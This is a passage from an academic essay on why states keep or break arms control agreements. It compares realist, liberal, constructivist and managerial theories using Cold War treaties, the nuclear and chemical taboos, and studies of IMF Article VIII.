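The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little before 1963, although both expected a long rivalry and found the arms race costly. If the shadow of the future sustains agreements, two rivals that expected to face each other for decades should have found them easy to make.

Fearon argues that states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce one. There are nearly always several deals that both sides would prefer to none, but they disagree about which is best. The longer they expect a deal to last, the more each side gains from getting the version it prefers, so each has more reason to hold out until the other concedes.

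He models this as a war of attrition over two possible deals. In one example, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more to a state than the worse one, measured against having no deal. If both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the expected delay is one year, and they have about a 63 per cent chance of settling within that year. The expected delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so a rate of 2 per cent would make it five years.

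These figures come from the least efficient equilibrium of the game, and in others the states settle sooner. They might also settle sooner if they could split the difference, though bargaining theory gives no clear answer. The model still suggests, contrary to the usual advice, that a short-term agreement may be easier to conclude than a permanent one, because less depends on its terms.

A June 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, fits the model well. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this advantage gave Washington bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. He supported President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual aerial inspection mainly as a way to deflect public pressure for arms control while the United States pulled ahead.

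Monitoring problems also mattered. Moscow refused inspections on its territory because it expected the inspectors to spy, and Washington argued that disarmament was unenforceable without inspections. The superpowers made progress on weapons and tests that they could monitor from outside. Under the 1963 test ban, each could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere and respond with its own tests. Once they had reconnaissance satellites, they could negotiate limits on missiles and missile defences. The hardest disputes were then about which weapons to count and how many each side could have. Fearon acknowledges that he could not measure leaders' discount rates, so the history illustrates his model but does not test it.

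Such talks are also unreliable evidence that governments worry little about cheating. Governments have no reason to negotiate seriously about a subject if they expect that no deal on it could be enforced. The serious negotiations that scholars study are therefore mostly those in which enforcement already looked possible.

More recently, governments have held out for concessions on other subjects. Weisiger (2024) wrote in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that some Russian officials wanted to save nuclear arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine, while American officials did not want to offer anything in return that would help Russia win the war. A government that seems eager for an agreement encourages the other to demand more. Institutionalists usually count links between issues as a strength because they give a violator more to lose, but here they kept the two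 governments from starting serious talks.

### Voters, courts and industries

Domestic-politics liberals ask where a state's interests come from. In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), Moravcsik argued that every government represents some groups in its society, and that what those groups want shapes foreign policy more than the balance of power does. On this view, a state may abandon an agreement because a different coalition has taken control, even if foreign threats have not changed. This explains the timing of Japan's exit from the naval treaties better than realism does, since the exit followed a purge of the treaties' supporters in the navy.

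Domestic politics can also make a promise harder to break. Fearon argued in a 1994 article on international crises that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support at home. The risk of these losses, which he called audience costs, makes the threat more believable abroad. Other scholars have applied the idea to treaties, and Tomz's survey experiments on breaches of international law give it some support.

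Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that audience costs rarely matter in real crises, partly because leaders avoid explicit threats and partly because the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. The first reason is weaker for treaties, which are explicit and public. The second still applies fully, because voters who think a treaty was a mistake may reward the leader who abandons it.

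Voters also have to know what their government is doing. Simmons describes a theory by Xinyuan Dai in which international bodies that cannot punish anyone still affect behaviour, because voters learn from their reports whether the government has kept its promises. The reports matter when the group that wants compliance is large and learns something new from them. Both conditions are harder to meet in security matters, because governments classify the relevant facts and the benefits of an arms limit are spread thinly across the whole population.

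Some groups have a concentrated interest in a security agreement. American chemical manufacturers lobbied for ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, partly because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it. The convention also requires each member to make the banned activities a crime at home. In a country with independent courts, officials running a secret weapons programme would risk prosecution, and anyone who refused to take part could cite the law.

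Domestic groups can oppose restraint just as effectively. In the 1950s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had institutional reasons to favour an arms build-up, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that they could block concessions Eisenhower might have made. Fearon replied that they had no formal veto, though their testimony could turn Congress against an agreement. Weapons laboratories and contractors often have more to lose from a treaty than any one voter has to gain, so this version of liberalism gives no general reason to expect compliance.

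### Democracies, elections and the American president

Many liberals nevertheless think that democracies make firmer commitments. A democratic government usually has to win a vote in its legislature before it can join a treaty, and few leaders would make that political effort for a promise they meant to break. Simmons cites Lisa Martin's finding that US presidents tend to use formal treaties, which need the Senate's approval, for their most valuable agreements, and to make the rest on their own authority. A free press and an organised opposition also make secret violations riskier. Simmons adds that many citizens of liberal democracies have a stake in predictable relations with other countries, which may be why these democracies often have better compliance records.

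But elections regularly replace the people who made the promise. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that shifting majorities make democracies less reliable allies in wartime, and they found some statistical support for this. In 2009, Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found instead that autocracies became more likely to abandon an alliance when a new leader with a different base of support took power, while democracies did not. Both studies concern alliances, which often have support from several political parties. An arms control treaty that one party dislikes from the start has less protection when that party takes power.

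In the United States, a treaty can be hard to join and easy to leave. Under the Constitution, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to join a treaty, but there is no provision for leaving one. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In December 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter could end the treaty on his own. Four justices considered it a political question outside the courts' role, and another thought the courts should wait until Congress as a whole had confronted the president.

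Later presidents have treated the power to withdraw from treaties as theirs. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and a federal judge dismissed a challenge by 32 members of the House. Congress later tried to slow such decisions with a 2019 law that required the administration to notify it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. In 2023 Congress forbade any president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but it is uncertain whether the courts would enforce this.

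Political commitments have even less protection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran never went to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump announced in 2018 that the United States was leaving it.

A two-thirds Senate vote shows foreign governments that support for a treaty is broad, but the signal is weaker because the senators who cast it have no settled right to a say in ending the treaty. A later president who wanted to rejoin would probably need two-thirds again, so one administration can make a withdrawal that its successors cannot easily reverse. Foreign governments dealing with Washington have to consider who might win the next election as well as who signed. They may ask for benefits early or keep their own forces in reserve, and either makes a deep agreement harder to reach.

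### Predictions and the problem of high stakes

Both families of liberal theorists agree that the balance of power does not determine what states do, but they differ on how a state will act once its interests have shifted.

| Choice | Institutionalists expect | Domestic-politics liberals expect | What would count against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | It rises with the speed of detection and the value of future deals | It depends on whether groups that favour the agreement can punish the government | Neither monitoring nor strong domestic supporters make any difference |
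| Secret violation | States cheat where detection is slow or the response is weak | States cheat where the press, courts and opposition cannot expose them | States with free institutions cheat as much as others, even under close monitoring |
| Exceptions | States use them sparingly and give reasons, to keep the others cooperating | Governments use them when an important group at home needs relief | States invoke exceptions freely and pay no price abroad or at home |
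| Exit | States stay while the agreement still provides benefits or information | States leave after a change of government or ruling coalition | Exits follow shifts in power, whoever governs and whatever the agreement still provides |

Realists reply that the repeated game assumes the victim of cheating can retaliate, and so leaves out the main danger, which is that a state may fall too far behind in weapons to do so. Fearon makes a similar point about civil wars, where a faction that seizes power can leave its opponents too weak to retaliate.

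The earlier condition can include this risk. Let q be the chance that a violation gives a lasting advantage, so that the violator goes on collecting 5 even after the other side finds out. With probability 1 − q the victim responds and the violator's payoff falls to 1, as before. After discovery the violator then expects 1 + 4q in each round, and complying is at least as good only if

δⁿ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q)

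A government with δ = 0.9 will comply at lags of up to six years when q is zero, four years when q is 0.2 and one year when q is 0.4. Once q reaches 0.5, no amount of patience or monitoring is enough to make a government comply. Patience may even make compliance less likely, because a government that cares more about the future has more reason to strike or arm before a rival overtakes it.

Liberals reply that the terms of an agreement affect both n and q. Inspectors can look for early steps, such as construction or the purchase of materials, long before a weapon is ready. The parties can reduce their forces in stages, so that cheating at any stage gains little, and each can keep enough in reserve to recover from a surprise. The superpowers had thousands of nuclear warheads by the 1970s, so a few hidden missiles would not have left either side defenceless. In such cases q was close to zero,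 and reciprocity could work even for nuclear weapons.

Liberal theory can explain compliance even when the stakes are high. Whether it does depends on whether one violation can produce an advantage that the other side cannot undo, and on how soon the other side would find out. The argument is much weaker for a technology that gives a decisive lead to the first state to develop it, or one that a state can develop in secret faster than others can respond.

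## The constructivist view: norms and legal reasons shape what states want

Constructivists trace a state's interests largely to ideas that governments share about who they are and how states like them should behave. Realists and institutionalists take those interests as given and ask how the state will pursue them, while domestic-politics liberals trace them to groups inside the country. Alexander Wendt, a founder of constructivism, pointed out in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones because of its relationship with each country.

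Constructivists who study agreements focus on norms. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Some norms only restrict a state's behaviour, so a government may want nuclear weapons and still hold back. Others help shape how a state sees itself, and a government that has absorbed such a norm may not want the weapons at all. An agreement can therefore change what a state wants as well as the consequences it faces for a violation.

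The game between two rivals shows the difference. Suppose A's leaders come to believe that it is wrong to break the agreement while B keeps it, and that they feel this as a cost *c*. They feel no such cost if B violates too. If *p* is again the chance that B complies, complying is still worth 3*p* to A, but the value of violating falls from 5*p* + (1 − *p*) to (5 − *c*)*p* + (1 − *p*). Complying is at least as good when

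*p* ≥ 1/(*c* − 1)

With *c* = 3, A complies if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to comply, and with *c* = 5, 25 per cent is enough. If *c* is below 2, A will not comply however much it trusts B, as in the original game.

Bad publicity could also mean a loss of 3 for A, but only if someone discovers the violation. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the average loss falls to 1.5 and A violates. If leaders themselves feel that a violation is wrong, that loss doesn't depend on discovery. The best evidence for constructivism would therefore be a state choosing not to commit a valuable violation it could have hidden, which is very hard to observe.

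### How officials come to want something else

Constructivists use the term "socialisation" for the process by which newcomers adopt a group's norms. In *Social States*, Johnston studied Chinese diplomats in arms control and regional security forums between 1980 and 2000, when China was still new to many of them. He distinguished three ways that taking part might have influenced these officials. They might copy the group's procedures because they did not yet know what worked (mimicking). They might change their conduct to win approval or avoid disapproval, without changing their minds (social influence). They might also come to see China's interests differently because other participants convinced them (persuasion). Johnston concluded that growing contact made Chinese officials more willing to accept arms control commitments that limited China itself.

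China's signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 is hard for realists to explain, because a ban would preserve a large American lead in knowledge about warheads. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. Johnston attributed the decision mainly to social influence, meaning that Beijing did not want to be blamed for wrecking a treaty that most governments supported. A realist can answer that China finished its last series of tests two months before signing and did not ratify the treaty in the years Johnston studied. The case is better evidence that China cared about disapproval than that it had changed its view of its interests.

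Checkel argued in *Why Comply?* that persuasion works best in private discussion rather than public bargaining, and on officials who face an unfamiliar problem and have few settled beliefs about it. Officials of long-standing nuclear rivals seldom fit that description.

Social pressure without persuasion may produce an agreement that requires little change from states. Mantilla argues in *Deflective Cooperation* that governments under pressure to create an institution, but divided over whether it is a good idea, may set up a weak one to save face. His evidence comes from Cold War talks on conventional weapons.

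### Legitimate rules

In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), the American international lawyer Thomas Franck asked why states obey many rules that nobody enforces, even when obedience goes against their short-term interests. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, he argued that governments feel a pull towards rules they see as legitimate, meaning rules they believe were made and applied by the right process. In his account, the pull is stronger if a rule has a clear meaning, carries recognised marks of authority, fits the principles behind other rules, and rests on accepted procedures for making law.

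Franck illustrates clarity with the legal edge of the continental shelf. A 1958 convention put it at a depth of 200 metres, or further out if a state could exploit the seabed there, so the limit moved whenever drilling technology improved. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea replaced this with a long formula based on measured distances and depths. A government can more easily evade a vague rule by reinterpreting it than a rule that sets a distance in nautical miles.

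A lawsuit in the 1980s tested whether legitimacy matters when a rule leaves the decision to the state. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over American support for rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The United States had accepted the court's authority except in domestic matters, and had reserved the right to decide which matters those were. It could have tried to end the case by calling it domestic. State Department lawyers considered this but used other arguments. Franck saw their choice as some support for an implied duty of good faith, even in a clause that lets the state judge for itself. This fits Schwelb's reading of the supreme-interests clause. But when the court rejected the American arguments about jurisdiction, the United States refused to take part in the rest of the case, so good faith restricted its arguments more than its actions.

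### The life cycle of norms

Finnemore and Sikkink describe how a new norm spreads. First, campaigners whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments, usually with the help of an organisation. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, campaigned for wounded soldiers after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, and helped found what became the Red Cross. If enough states accept the norm, others quickly follow in a cascade, partly because they want approval abroad, legitimacy at home and self-esteem. Finally, officials take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

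Women's suffrage followed this pattern. By 1930, more than 80 years after the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights, only 20 states had adopted it, but some 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel landmines spread much faster. About 60 governments backed the ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. In both cases, support grew faster once about a third of the world's states had accepted the norm.

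The one-third figure is drawn from past successful campaigns, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of when the tipping point will come. They add that some states matter more than others, particularly those whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. France and Britain joined the landmine ban even though they had produced landmines, but the United States stayed out. The model allows for norms that never catch on, but it has no stage at which an accepted norm weakens. Yet several European states near Russia have recently left the landmine treaty.

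### Having to give reasons

A government that breaks a norm usually tries to explain itself. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that when the United States defended its need for landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them, because otherwise it would have had no need to explain.

The explanations a government gives can also limit what it does next. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) uses the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk as its main example. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 700 kilometres from the border and pointed across Siberia. Moscow said that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. American officials contested this explanation for years, until the Soviet government had to choose between openly defying the treaty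 and giving up the radar, and it gave up the radar. Legal argument was not the only pressure on Moscow, because Washington had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, State Department lawyers advised that the United States could not lawfully use force unless the Organization of American States approved. Chayes and Chayes claim only that this advice contributed to President Kennedy's choice of a naval quarantine over an air strike. Abram Chayes was the department's chief lawyer at the time, so he was a well-informed source but hardly a neutral one.

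### The managerial school

Chayes and Chayes's article became the founding statement of the managerial school, which overlaps with constructivism but relies less on changes in identity. Its starting assumption is that states tend to comply. Officials have little time to recalculate the value of every treaty, so they follow the existing rule unless something important changes. Members have usually spent years negotiating the treaty to fit their interests, and have sometimes learned what those interests are in the process. Officials also feel obliged to keep their country's promises. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can prove this tendency from the record, or the realist claim that states comply only when it suits them.

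On this view, deliberate breaches are rare, and non-compliance usually results from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or the time that change takes. Washington charged Moscow with many violations every year, but Chayes and Chayes thought all except Krasnoyarsk were open to honest dispute. After the Soviet Union broke up, some of its successor states may have lacked the money or skill to destroy the weapons covered by the START treaty. START also spread its reductions over seven years, so a count taken halfway through would be weak evidence about compliance.

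If these are the causes, punishment is mostly the wrong remedy. Chayes and Chayes favour settling disputes over wording, giving technical and financial help, and making states' conduct easier to see. When persuasion fails, better-designed rules may work. For years, governments tried with little success to limit the amount of oil that tankers discharged at sea, because discharges were hard to measure. In 1978 they required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port, and compliance came close to 100 per cent.

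The school's case is weaker for arms control than for the environment. Chayes and Chayes point out that any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so lack of capacity can't excuse a violation of that ban. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that good compliance may reflect shallow treaties, which require little of states. But Chayes and Chayes make one strong point about security, that the superpowers tolerated a good deal of suspected cheating as long as it did not upset the central bargain.

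### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States did not use one against the Soviet Union, but the United States also fought several opponents that had no nuclear weapons without using its own. Nina Tannenwald argued in a 1999 article, and in her 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*, that American leaders came to see nuclear use as something a civilised state does not do.

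Nina Tannenwald compared American decisions about Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. In 1945 officials hardly debated whether to use the bomb. In 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles agreed in a private meeting that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. By 1991 President George H. W. Bush had ruled out a nuclear response even to an Iraqi chemical attack, although his administration publicly hinted that it might respond with nuclear weapons.

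Practical reasons also counted against nuclear use in these wars. In Korea, the United States had to consider a Soviet response and the needs of a possible war in Europe. In 1991 a study for General Colin Powell found that seriously damaging a single armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. The 1953 meeting is the most convincing part of Tannenwald's evidence, because Eisenhower and Dulles had no audience to impress. But it shows that the two leaders were frustrated by other people's disapproval and had not absorbed the norm themselves.

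Survey experiments later raised doubts about how widely Americans shared the nuclear taboo. For their 2013 article *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a sample of Americans a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version. About 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance was 45 per cent.

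Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Their respondents read about a war that began when Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier. A ground invasion had stalled, and finishing it would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was to bomb the Iranian city of Mashhad and force a surrender. The table shows how many respondents preferred the bombing to continuing the invasion.

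| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | About 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | About 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | About 67% |

In both nuclear versions, about 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike.

An aversion that weakens this much when the weapon becomes useful is not a taboo in the ordinary sense. Constructivists can reply that survey respondents bear no responsibility for the result, and that presidents facing real decisions have repeatedly refrained from using nuclear weapons. Some aversion remains, since most respondents in the Syrian scenario chose conventional missiles when both kinds worked equally well. But Tannenwald argued that public opposition played a large part in creating the taboo. If the public would support nuclear use in a bad war, future presidents have less disapproval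 to fear than she supposed.

### The chemical weapons taboo

Richard Price made a similar argument about chemical weapons in a 1995 article and a 1997 book. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had an effective one. The ban failed in the First World War, but Price thought it had set gas apart as a weapon whose use needed a special excuse. Finnemore and Sikkink report that he denied that chemical weapons are more terrible than others and stressed their association with poison, which was already forbidden.

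In the Second World War the main armies in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. Germany held back even when it was losing. The United States did not use gas on Japanese island garrisons, which is harder to explain by deterrence because the garrisons had little means of replying in kind. Fear of retaliation elsewhere also played a part, as did many officers' dislike of an awkward weapon. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan in China, Iraq against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s, and Syria against rebel areas. As realists would expect, none of these victims could retaliate effectively in kind. The attackers' statements are clearer evidence of a taboo, since they usually denied using gas or claimed a special justification.

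### Law as a limit and a licence

Governments that care about legal reasons also have a motive to find ones that suit them. In *How to Do Things with International Law* (2017), Ian Hurd argued that law permits as well as forbids. The UN Charter bans the use of force but allows self-defence against an armed attack. A government that wants to use force therefore presents it as self-defence, and if others accept the claim, the law makes its war more respectable. On this account, exploitation is a normal use of law, limited by what other governments will accept.

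Sometimes a state does what a rule literally requires while defeating its purpose. Zoltán Búzás called this evasion in a 2017 article and illustrated it with the treatment of Roma minorities in Europe. Evasion appeals to a government that doesn't want to follow a norm but wants to avoid the consequences of openly breaking the law. This form of exploitation is possible because a written rule rarely covers everything the norm behind it was meant to prevent.

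An older example comes from arms control. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the enemy's trenches. Germany could then argue that it had not broken the 1899 declaration, which banned only projectiles that spread gas.

The American missile defence programme of the 1980s shows how law can both restrict and permit the same activity. Congress insisted that tests respect the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, which prohibited testing the "components" of a space-based system. The administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each test against detailed rules. Chayes and Chayes report that the unit applied the rules conscientiously and usually concluded that the equipment lacked the power, or some other feature, needed to count as a component. But the rules were secret, and outsiders often could not see the equipment's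 limitations. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

More precise drafting only partly solves the problem. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had five articles, while START was as thick as a telephone book. The detail Franck recommended makes a rule harder to reinterpret, but a long list of prohibitions can imply that everything else is allowed.

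### What constructivists and managerialists predict

The managerial school's predictions differ from those of constructivists mainly in how they explain a violation.

| Choice | Constructivists expect | Managerialists expect | What would count against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | States keep a norm they have absorbed even when breaking it would pay | States comply by routine, and fail through unclear rules, weak capacity or delay | Capable states regularly break clear rules when it pays |
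| Secret violation | It is rare where leaders accept the norm, and violators deny it | It is rare, and most suspected cases have another explanation | States cheat whenever they expect to escape detection |
| Exceptions | States look for readings that others will accept, or keep only to the letter | Most disputes are honest and yield to discussion | States invoke exceptions without giving reasons, and others don't mind |
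| Exit | It follows a change in what leaders think proper, and they justify it by the treaty's own standards | It is rare while the members can adapt the treaty | States leave when the balance of costs shifts, and see no need to explain |

### Is justification cheap talk?

Goldsmith and Posner objected to using the reasons governments give in public as evidence of their motives. Such statements are easy to make, and governments have always justified self-interested policies in the language of law and morality. If every government can find a lawyer to defend what it has already decided to do, its speeches can't show why it acted. This objection could apply to the Cuban case. Many international lawyers thought even the quarantine was inconsistent with the UN Charter, and no one knows whether Kennedy would have given up the use of force if the Organization of American States had voted against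 him.

Constructivists reply that a legal reason has consequences for a government once others can hold it to that reason. If one side adopts a permissive reading of an agreement, its rival can later use the same reading. A factual claim can also turn out to be false, as the Soviet account of the Krasnoyarsk radar did. Finnemore and Sikkink treat justification as evidence that a norm exists, and treat whether the norm changed behaviour as a separate question.

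This answers only part of the objection. A public excuse restrains a government if others can check the facts and are willing to reject the excuse. American officials could see where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it pointed. Soviet officials had no comparable way to check the design limits on American missile defence tests, so Washington's assurances were much closer to cheap talk.

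## Do agreements change what states do, or record what they would do anyway?

Realists, liberals and constructivists all accept that states keep most of the agreements they sign. Realists think governments mostly agree to do what they already intend to do, while liberals and constructivists think the agreements cause some of the restraint. Both accounts predict high compliance, so the compliance rate can't show which is right.

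Selection makes an agreement's effect hard to measure, because states choose which agreements to join, and those that join differ from those that stay out. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have little interest in a weapon and 20 want it. Without a treaty, 5 per cent of the uninterested states and 50 per cent of the interested ones would try to build it. Now suppose that 76 uninterested states and 4 interested ones join a treaty that changes no state's behaviour. About 7 per cent of the members will try to build the weapon, against 41 per cent of the non-members. The treaty appears to have cut the rate by 34 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from which states joined.

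### Shallow treaties and easy compliance

Downs and colleagues used the selection problem against the managerial school. They agreed that states generally comply with treaties and rarely punish violations, but denied that punishment is therefore unnecessary. A shallow treaty gives states little reason to cheat, so their compliance without enforcement does not show whether they would comply with a more demanding one.

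A model of two states cutting tariffs shows that deeper cuts need the threat of longer retaliation. Without a treaty, both states charge tariffs of 100 per cent. With one, each threatens to answer cheating by raising its tariffs again for a time. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs the model assumes, but in general, states that cannot threaten enough punishment have to settle for a shallower treaty, which they will then keep.

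If this is right, treaties that are both deep and weakly enforced should be rare. Downs and colleagues looked for them among American arms agreements since 1945. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles froze the number of American launchers for land-based missiles and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. The 1979 SALT II treaty required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed 40 per cent more land-based missiles with several warheads by 1985. It left room for 50 to 70 per cent more nuclear weapons, counting cruise missiles on bombers.

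Some later agreements were much deeper. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, and START cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent. Neither relied on formal penalties. Downs and colleagues doubted that these were real exceptions, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing. But the Soviet Union signed the 1987 treaty four years before it dissolved. A theory that discounts every deep treaty because the parties' interests had changed is also very hard to refute.

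Trade is a better test, because governments deepened the rules in one field over several decades. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members authorised sanctions only once. When they accepted more demanding rules in the 1990s and created the World Trade Organization, they also made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) found a similar pattern in a set of multilateral environmental agreements, with a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement. Governments evidently attach stronger penalties to more demanding agreements, which the managerial school does not predict. The correlation does not show that the penalties made states comply.

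### The managerial reply

Managerialists answer that punishment works poorly between states even when an agreement is deep. They say it hurts both the states that impose it and members that kept their word, and that it looks illegitimate because it is mostly used by powerful states against weak ones. Some theorists go further, arguing that strong penalties keep states from joining at all and so prevent the discussion and learning that would gradually deepen an agreement. Downs replied with data on 21 environmental agreements, which he thought cast doubt on whether agreements reliably deepen this way.

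Downs and colleagues conceded that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they complained that governments know little about how to produce such changes deliberately and rather more about how to punish violations.

The two sides even disagreed about why the 1978 rule on oil tankers' ballast tanks succeeded. Managerialists credited easy inspection, but Downs and colleagues pointed out that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Easy inspection and the heavy penalty took effect together, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

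The interwar naval treaties are stronger evidence that some violations are deliberate. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their announced size by about 20 per cent. Neither vague wording nor a lack of skill explains excesses that large. Downs and colleagues weakened their list by including the *Yamato*, which was built after the limits expired.

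### A test from monetary law

To measure a treaty's effect statistically, researchers need many states that joined at different times and whose conduct they can observe every year. The treaty must also bring few other rewards, or they may mistake the effect of the rewards for that of the promise. Arms control treaties rarely meet these conditions, so researchers took their test case from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) explain in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* that Article VIII suits the test because accepting it is voluntary and the IMF neither pays members to accept it nor penalises them for breaking it.

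Beth Simmons began the debate with an article in 2000. Her data covered up to 133 IMF members and recorded whether each restricted payments in each year from 1967 to 1997. Members that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of the recorded years, and the others in 76 per cent. After controlling for economic conditions, she estimated that acceptance made a restriction up to 27 percentage points less likely. She thought that a government that accepted the article staked its reputation with financial markets on not restricting payments.

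von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that much of this difference existed before governments signed. The IMF usually urged a member to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most of its restrictions. In the four years or so before signing, the share of future signatories that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent. A government might have had some reason that no dataset records, such as a new faith in open markets, both to lift its restrictions and to sign. Ordinary statistical controls would then credit the treaty with the effects of that faith.

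To correct for this, von Stein estimated three linked equations, which predicted who would sign, restrictions among signatories, and restrictions among the rest. The model allowed unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restricting payments. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that made a state more likely to sign also made it less likely to impose restrictions. With this correction, signing made a restriction 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a government lifted its controls, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screens states, because governments unwilling to comply don't take the trouble to qualify.

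Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government may join because it expects to comply, and then try harder to do so than other governments when unexpectedly tempted not to. If it lifted its restrictions because it planned to sign, the treaty also partly caused that earlier improvement. Von Stein had anticipated this last point, noting that signatories were more likely to impose restrictions in later years than in the year they signed, which would be odd if they were trying to build a reputation.

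Simmons and Hopkins also criticised the statistics in von Stein's model. One variable equalled one only in years after a state had signed, so it predicted membership perfectly, and a model of this kind has no valid solution when that happens. When they reran the model without its correction for hidden influences, the estimated effect one year after a state's last restriction rose only from about 13 to 16 points. Most of the drop from 27 points therefore came from other choices, particularly how the model handled the time since a state's last restriction.

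They preferred matching, which compares each signatory with a similar state that did not sign. They looked at 66 countries over six-year windows around the date of signing, and found matches for 42 to 47 of them, depending on how gaps in the data were filled. Each match had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. Signing reduced the chance of a restriction by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature and 24.2 in the next. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure ran from 3.9 to 43.1, and von Stein's figure of 13 is well within that range.

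Matching also works only if researchers have measured every important difference between the two groups. Simmons and Hopkins used openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system to indicate a government's will to liberalise. Braumoeller and colleagues doubted that these indirect measures are enough. In their simulations, where the treaty effect was known and a hidden factor influenced both signing and behaviour, matching estimates were off by 41 to 145 per cent. Their own model, which allows for hidden influences as von Stein's did but makes less rigid assumptions about their shape, was off by at most 7 per cent.

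The model's estimate of the effect of Article VIII was smaller than Simmons's, but the effect lasted longer. Signing reduced the chance of a restriction by an average of 5.9 percentage points among the states that signed, and the effect stayed between 5 and 10 points for a decade. States that did not sign would have had to change more, by an average of 10.5 points, which is the screening that von Stein described. One weakness of this model is its assumption that what neighbouring countries do affects a state's restrictions only by making it more likely to sign, since a government might also copy its neighbours' open policies directly.

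| Study | How it dealt with selection | Estimated fall in the chance of a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons (2000) | Controls for measured conditions | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Models hidden reasons for signing | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches signatories with similar states | 17.7 points in the year of signing, 24.2 in the next |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models hidden reasons with looser assumptions | 5.9 points on average for signatories, lasting a decade |

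The raw gap between signatories and other members was 50 points, and even on the highest estimate the promise accounted for only a little over half of it. All four studies still found some effect. Realists can accept this quite easily, since currency restrictions are visible to everyone and threaten no state's survival.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

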